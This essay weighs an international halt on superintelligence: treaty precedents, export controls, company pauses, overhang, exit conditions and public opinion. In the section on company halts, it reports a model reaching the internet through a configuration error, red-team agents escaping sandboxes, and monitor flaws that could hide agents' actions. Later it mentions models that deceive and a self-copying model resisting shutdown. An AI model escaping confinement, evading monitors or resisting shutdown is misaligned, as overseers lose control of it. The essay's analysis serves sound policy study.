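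India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret programme until 1991 while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. The treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it, so its most powerful members gave up the least, whereas under a ban on superintelligence the United States and China would have to give up the most.

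Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks on nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But each side already had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance, whereas one hidden AI project might. The inspections also did not last. Russia suspended its participation in the final treaty, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

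A ban can fail badly without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for years despite it. Negotiators drafted an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets and its biodefence research. AI companies would also object that inspections put their secrets at risk. Large data centres are harder to hide than biological weapons, so an AI ban that relied on counting chips would be more likely to work than one that relied on inspecting laboratories.

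In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. He said incorrectly that every country signed it within two years; universal ratification took until 2009. Even so, the protocol is one of the most successful treaties ever made. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The draft AI treaty copies the trade restrictions, but nobody can offer a safe substitute for superintelligence.

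American export controls on AI chips differ from all of these because China never agreed to them. Since October 2022 they have made it harder for Chinese companies to get the best chips, and Chhabra said in 2025 that computing power was the only critical resource in which China meaningfully lagged. Those companies have still stayed within a year of the frontier. Smugglers have got around the rules, and Huawei has gained customers who can no longer rely on Nvidia. The American government has also changed its position. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Controls like these can slow a rival down, but only while the country imposing them is willing to forgo the revenue from sales.

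### The companies' own halts

Companies can stop much faster than governments can negotiate, and in 2026 two of the leading ones did so for short periods.

OpenAI halted work on its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Its report said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use". This wording may have let the first stage of training continue, because that stage needs no tools. Many headlines said simply that OpenAI had paused training.

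During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring. On 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, it resumed internal use of the models and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

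OpenAI disclosed this to the public about three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but neither had verified this.

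A halt can also apply to release rather than training. On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Stopping a release protects customers, but the model could still escape while the company is testing it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Its existing models remain available, and it may extend the delay if it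 is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic has also set a 14-day period during which any new model that advances the frontier cannot help develop later models, except on safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants a law to extend this period to between 60 and 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents his company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

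He called the six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is between a ninth and a quarter of the lead he estimates America has. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. The company halts are good evidence that stopping is technically simple, but weak evidence that a ban would hold. Each company chose what to stop, decided when the danger had passed, and could expect to resume work before its competitors had gained much.

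### Overhang

A longer halt creates another problem, known as overhang. Chips and ideas can accumulate while large training runs are banned, so the first run afterwards may be a much bigger step than any before it.

Suppose that without a halt the combined effect of larger runs and better methods stays at 15-fold a year, fivefold from the runs and threefold from the methods. Now suppose that governments forbid larger runs for three years but let everything else continue. If the chips available for a run grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, about the recent growth rate of chip sales, there will be 2.5³, or about 16, times as many. Methods will be 3³, or 27, times as efficient. The first run after the halt could then have the effect of about 420 times as much compute as the last one before it. In years of ordinary progress this is

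ln 420 / ln 15 ≈ 2.2.

The table compares this with a stricter halt that freezes the stock of chips and cuts the yearly improvement in methods to a factor of 1.5.

| Policy for three years | More chips | Better methods | Combined effect | Ordinary progress it equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 125 times | 27 times | 3,375 times | 3 years, spread out |
| Halt on larger runs only | 16 times | 27 times | 420 times | 2.2 years, in one step |
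| Halt on runs, chips and most research | None | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 5 months, in one step |

The halt on larger runs would delay AI by only about nine months, and then more than two years of progress would come at once. That might be worse than no halt, since safety researchers would have no intermediate models to study. The stricter halt would leave little overhang and gain more than two and a half years.

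The example probably exaggerates the overhang from the weaker halt. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, and researchers would find it harder to test new methods. Governments could also raise the limit in steps, with time to test the models at each level, but they would have to keep enforcing limits when everyone expected them to end.

### Belrose's case against a pause

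Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at the nonprofit EleutherAI, made overhang part of a wider argument against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers learn to align AI by trying methods on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would interrupt this and send them back to theorising about systems they could not examine, as they did before modern AI. She thinks much of that earlier work turned out to be irrelevant. She was also fairly optimistic about alignment, because developers can see and adjust every number in a model.

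Belrose argued that if only some countries paused, research would move to less careful ones. Belrose also argued that a worldwide pause would require so much policing that it might lead to tyranny, and that governments would be unlikely to end it at the right time. If they ended it too early, the overhang would make progress dangerously fast.

The policy researcher David Manheim replied in the same online debate that serious advocates want lasting international governance, not just a brief halt. Scher and colleagues would also restrict chips and research, which would prevent most of the overhang. But those restrictions need the most policing, which strengthens Belrose's other objection.

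Her point about learning from real systems was probably right in 2023, and even Amodei agrees with it. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense then, because studying alignment risks in the models of the time was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks this has changed because current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

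The remaining disagreement is about how well lessons from today's models will apply to much more intelligent ones. If they do apply well, a pause of a few years would let researchers catch up, but if not, researchers might spend the whole pause solving the wrong problems, and a longer pause would not help much. Given this uncertainty, Scher and colleagues prepare for a long halt. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

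### Deciding when to end it

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions for lifting a ban than the October 2025 petition, which requires only scientific agreement and public support. They suggest waiting until alignment research has had years of success, there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single internationally monitored project would then develop superintelligence. They leave the details open and add that governments may want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first.

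These conditions are sensible, but it would be hard to judge whether they had been met. Researchers can build a record of solving problems only in systems the ban allows, and the ban exists because superintelligence may behave differently from those systems. A government that wanted to keep the ban could always say the evidence was not good enough. If the United States and China both had to agree to lift the ban, whichever was behind in AI would have a reason to refuse.

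OpenAI's proposal for common limits has a more concrete exit condition. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, the development of a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These are programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers and look for signs of bad behaviour. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports Pachocki's view that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If he is right, the new monitors are needed urgently. Companies would still have to agree on how good they must be.

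Developers might also cheat on the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity score would make it look less advanced than it was. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures, though he too sees drawbacks in using them to set a limit.

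Amodei would let a qualified agency set thresholds. According to Diario TI, the agency could block a model that exceeded the capability threshold if safety had not improved to match, but he has not suggested any values. A fixed end date would be the easiest condition to apply, and members could vote to renew the ban. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An end date protects people from a permanent ban, but developers would also know exactly when to have their chips ready.

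### What people would give up

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would leave an enormous number of people to die of diseases that AI could have cured.

Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on how much it reduces the risk of human extinction and how many deaths the AI it prevents would have averted. Suppose a ten-year halt reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 82 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in ten years, so the halt would save more lives than it lost if AI would have averted fewer than about 14% of those deaths. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will therefore oppose the halt unless it reduces the risk by much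 more than one point, while someone who expects slower medical progress, or who counts future generations, will support it. Neither the medical benefit nor the reduction in risk is known to within a factor of ten.

The other major drawback is the harm to liberty. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to monitor training, gather chips in a few places and keep track of researchers. They argue that superintelligence would be a greater danger, because between one and ten people might control it. They suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control.

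This is a fair comparison if the alternative is superintelligence in private hands. It is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, since people would then live under the controls without having avoided anything. Governments also tend to keep emergency powers. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's much milder plan. He said that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light regulation, but the officials would have that power regardless of his motives.

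### What governments and the public want

The Trump administration has opposed the kind of authority a treaty would need. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Since then the administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The draft treaty is designed to grow from small measures, and sharing information about accidents could be its first stage, though this would not restrict AI development.

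China has been more open to international rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative said that AI should remain under human control, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But the initiative also defends every country's right to develop AI and objects to technological barriers, mainly American export controls. China has not proposed a halt. The draft treaty's export controls target countries outside the agreement, so joining could appeal to China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip controls, and China may see little benefit in that.

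The British government has been unwilling to back an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the January debate in the Lords by asking about plans for one. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, spoke instead about the government's AI Security Institute, research funding and work with other countries. She said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones had already objected that nobody could regulate the use of a system more intelligent than the regulator.

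The peers disagreed more about whether a moratorium could work than about the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, thought it unenforceable. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapon and that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so al-Qaeda is not a realistic competitor now, though it could become one if training methods improve enough. Markham was also arguing against a one-sided moratorium, which Hunt had not proposed.

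Several peers mentioned Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. The promise commits him to little while that condition looks impossible, but it suggests that he sees the race as the obstacle. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the threat from authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone took part. If so, he and the campaigners disagree mainly about diplomacy; otherwise, a treaty with China would not win him over.

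Public support for slowing down is broad but depends on how the question is worded. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans in several ways about pausing some kinds of AI development, and between 58% and 61% were in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and estimated 51% support and 25% opposition. In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. People preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%, but someone could prefer that and still oppose any halt.

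The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, asked the poll question closest to the current proposals. In its October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. "Proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, and the poll doesn't measure whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or how long they would wait for a cure delayed by a ban.

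### How governments could lose the choice

Governments that reject a halt today might want one later. Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines whether they could still impose it. He describes 15 developments, in four groups, that could prevent them from doing so, and judges how easily governments could undo each development.

| Group | Developments | Can governments undo them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Too many untracked chips; chip production in too many places; ways to defeat monitoring | The first two with difficulty, the third more easily |
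| Limits on training | Training across many small sites; better methods; new kinds of AI; failed restrictions on research | Almost impossible for better methods and new kinds of AI, difficult for the others |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence; a less favourable balance of power | Difficult for dependence and the balance of power, easier for the others |

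Some of these problems make others worse. If governments expect a ban, they may secretly stockpile chips, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. The more people rely on AI at work and for companionship, the more votes a politician would lose by restricting it. A war between the United States and China would end negotiations and give both sides a stronger reason to race for advanced AI.

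The most alarming case is a dangerous model that can copy itself to new computers and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions. Even these might not work, because some data centres have shielding.

Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he sets no deadline for governments and recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little now: tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, paying for research on monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. Governments would also need most of these measures to slow AI down or steer it, so the measures would be useful even if nobody ever wanted a full halt.

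If no one can tell when the window is about to close, his advice applies every year regardless of the evidence, which weakens his argument. He also makes the measures sound more neutral than they are. A government that knows where every chip is can restrict AI much more easily, which people who distrust governments may not want. But he is right that a country can quickly abandon a chip register, while nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.
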